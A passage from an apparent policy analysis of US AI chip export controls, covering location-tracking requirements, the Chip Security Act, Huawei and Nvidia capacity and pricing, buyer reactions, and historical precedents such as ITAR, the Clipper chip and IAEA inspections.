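| 2030, with a very fast Chinese expansion | 12 to 18 million | Almost 100 million | 85 to 89% | 370 to 560 |

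The last column is an upper limit because nobody would use all of Huawei's chips for training, and most will probably run finished models. But it counts only one year's production, and older chips would still be working. Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year.

Control over American chips is much more useful against the largest projects. A 90-day run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations at 40 percent utilization would need about 3.2 million H100-equivalents. That is 14 percent of Nvidia's 2026 production but more than three and a half times Huawei's. If dangerous capabilities appear first in the biggest models, chip-based oversight can give governments some years in which nobody outside American reach can match those models. But chip-based oversight can't offer much assurance, even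 now, if a medium-sized project can be dangerous.

A well-chosen limit can still stop American chips from adding to the problem. A Chinese company that rented 760 H100s from one data centre, just under the November limit, could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. At that rate, it would need slightly more than a year to reach the European threshold.

### Would tracking features drive buyers away?

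ITAR pushed some satellite buyers towards European manufacturers, and tracking could similarly push chip buyers towards non-American suppliers. In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip, according to CSIS. Officials cited claims from American experts that the chips could be tracked or remotely disabled.

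In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia published it in Chinese and English and urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware features that track or disable chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company has since backed location checks through software, but its November announcement doesn't mention a way to disable a chip.

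This episode is weak evidence about how other buyers would react, because China was the target of the controls, its officials were already steering companies towards Chinese chips, and no law required the H20 to have tracking. But it suggests that even a rumour of a hidden switch can give a government a reason, or an excuse, to tell companies not to buy the chips.

CSIS argues that mandatory tracking would help chipmakers outside the United States, who could present themselves as neutral. It expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit even if their products are no better. It offers two precedents:

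- **The F-35 fighter jet.** Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying it, partly because they worry about American control through its software.
- **The Clipper chip.** In the 1990s the US government promoted an encryption chip whose keys it could obtain. European and Asian firms advertised alternatives that promised more privacy.

*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, adds the objection that the tracking features could give attackers a way into systems that allies rely on.

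In both of CSIS's precedents, buyers had other suppliers. Europe makes its own fighter jets, and a small company could write strong encryption software using published methods. No company in the four countries CSIS names sells large quantities of AI chips comparable to Nvidia's. A new supplier would probably need TSMC to make its chips. Because TSMC's factories depend on American tools, the United States could extend the same conditions to those chips through the foreign direct product rules.

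Chinese chips are the remaining alternative. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls them inferior and argues that location checks would let the Commerce Department approve more exports without supplying smugglers. Prices support the first claim. If Huawei's recent 60 percent price rise came on top of Epoch's guess of $20,000 per chip, a cloud company would need about $540 million of Ascend 950DTs to match $100 million of Nvidia's B300s on work limited by computing speed, or $160 million on work limited by memory speed. Even for the memory-limited work, the company would have to value freedom from tracking at more than half the price of the Nvidia chips to choose Huawei, which has few chips to spare.

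The few early reactions fit this arithmetic. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new rules "another hurdle" that affects honest customers, but said that if promising to use Nvidia's location tool helped to get licences, "by all means, we're going to do it".

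Limits on Chinese business seem to bother cloud companies more than location checks do. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business." A company can lose customers because of such a limit, while a location check has very little effect on an honest company.

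The price comparison also suggests that customers who run finished models might leave first, because that work is limited by memory speed, where Huawei's disadvantage is smallest. A government that wants a national chatbot might accept Huawei's Ascend chips years before a company that wants to train a leading model would. Conditions meant to supervise training could therefore last longer than those meant to supervise how people use AI.

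### Which design choices would help oversight last?

The 1999 satellite rules were so broad that American firms lost orders even for minor parts. The Chip Security Act would be narrower. It would cover AI chips for data centres and leave out consumer products, which should give far fewer buyers in third countries a reason to look elsewhere. But if a limit applies to each chip, a seller can design a product just below it, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. The November rule avoids this by counting the total computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies.

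Narrowing export controls does much less to stop the target country from building a substitute. Chinese companies want their own AI chips because they expect to lose access to the most important American ones, and shortening the list of controlled products won't reassure them about those chips.

Licences would also have to be quick and predictable. American suppliers of satellites and reactor fuel lost some customers because of delay or the fear of it. Location checks could make it safe to approve trusted buyers faster, and CSIS suggests a voluntary version in which companies that accept verification get simpler licensing. But the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a chance to block licences, which would make them less predictable. And under the Chip Security Act, a buyer in 2027 could not know what features the department might require in 2030.

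CSET recommends letting each company choose its own form of location check at first. After a trial period, the Commerce Department could require the methods it considers most suitable or leave the choice open. The trial would avoid committing everyone to a poor design, but it would prolong the uncertainty. Announcing its length in advance would reduce that uncertainty.

Expiring licences look the hardest to keep in place. A buyer would have to trust every future American administration to renew them, and the repeated changes to the rules on chips for China give little reason for that trust. Publishing the conditions for renewal would help somewhat, but a chip that could stop working is still more alarming than a licence that can be revoked under ITAR.

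Refusing to sell to China requires more help from other supplier countries than selling with conditions does. The leading designers of AI chips are American, so the United States can put conditions on their products largely by itself. To keep China from making its own chips, it needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict tools and South Korea to restrict memory. When it acted alone in 2022, European and Japanese firms sold China more tools. The MATCH Act would press allies to align their controls, which several EU governments oppose. That pressure may secure their agreement, but a rule they had helped to write would probably survive a change of government better. China's government has also denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That argument may appeal to countries whose firms sell to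 both sides.

Bringing new suppliers into the oversight system would matter most in the long run. By the time the United States lost its uranium monopoly, the IAEA was already doing most of the inspections, and most buyers had to accept them no matter who sold them fuel. The equivalent for AI would be rules for large data centres that apply no matter which company made the chips, with inspectors whom both American and Chinese suppliers accept.

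Current plans do not go nearly that far. CSET suggests that a trusted third party run the servers for location checks, but the US Commerce Department would certify that party. A July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025) begins with the hope that American technology will be "the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence". The draft aims to keep customers rather than supervise those who leave. The optional record of where exported chips are could still help to verify a treaty later, as Rehman points out.

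Bringing in China would be harder than bringing in Europe's uranium suppliers was. Most of those suppliers were American allies, while the chip controls are meant to hold back Chinese companies such as Huawei. But even the Soviet Union, America's main rival, agreed to the 1978 guidelines for nuclear exporters, presumably because it didn't want more countries to have nuclear weapons either. China's leaders might accept shared limits on AI for a similar reason. They would have little reason to enforce conditions that only the United States had chosen, especially on chips that China built because it could not buy American ones.
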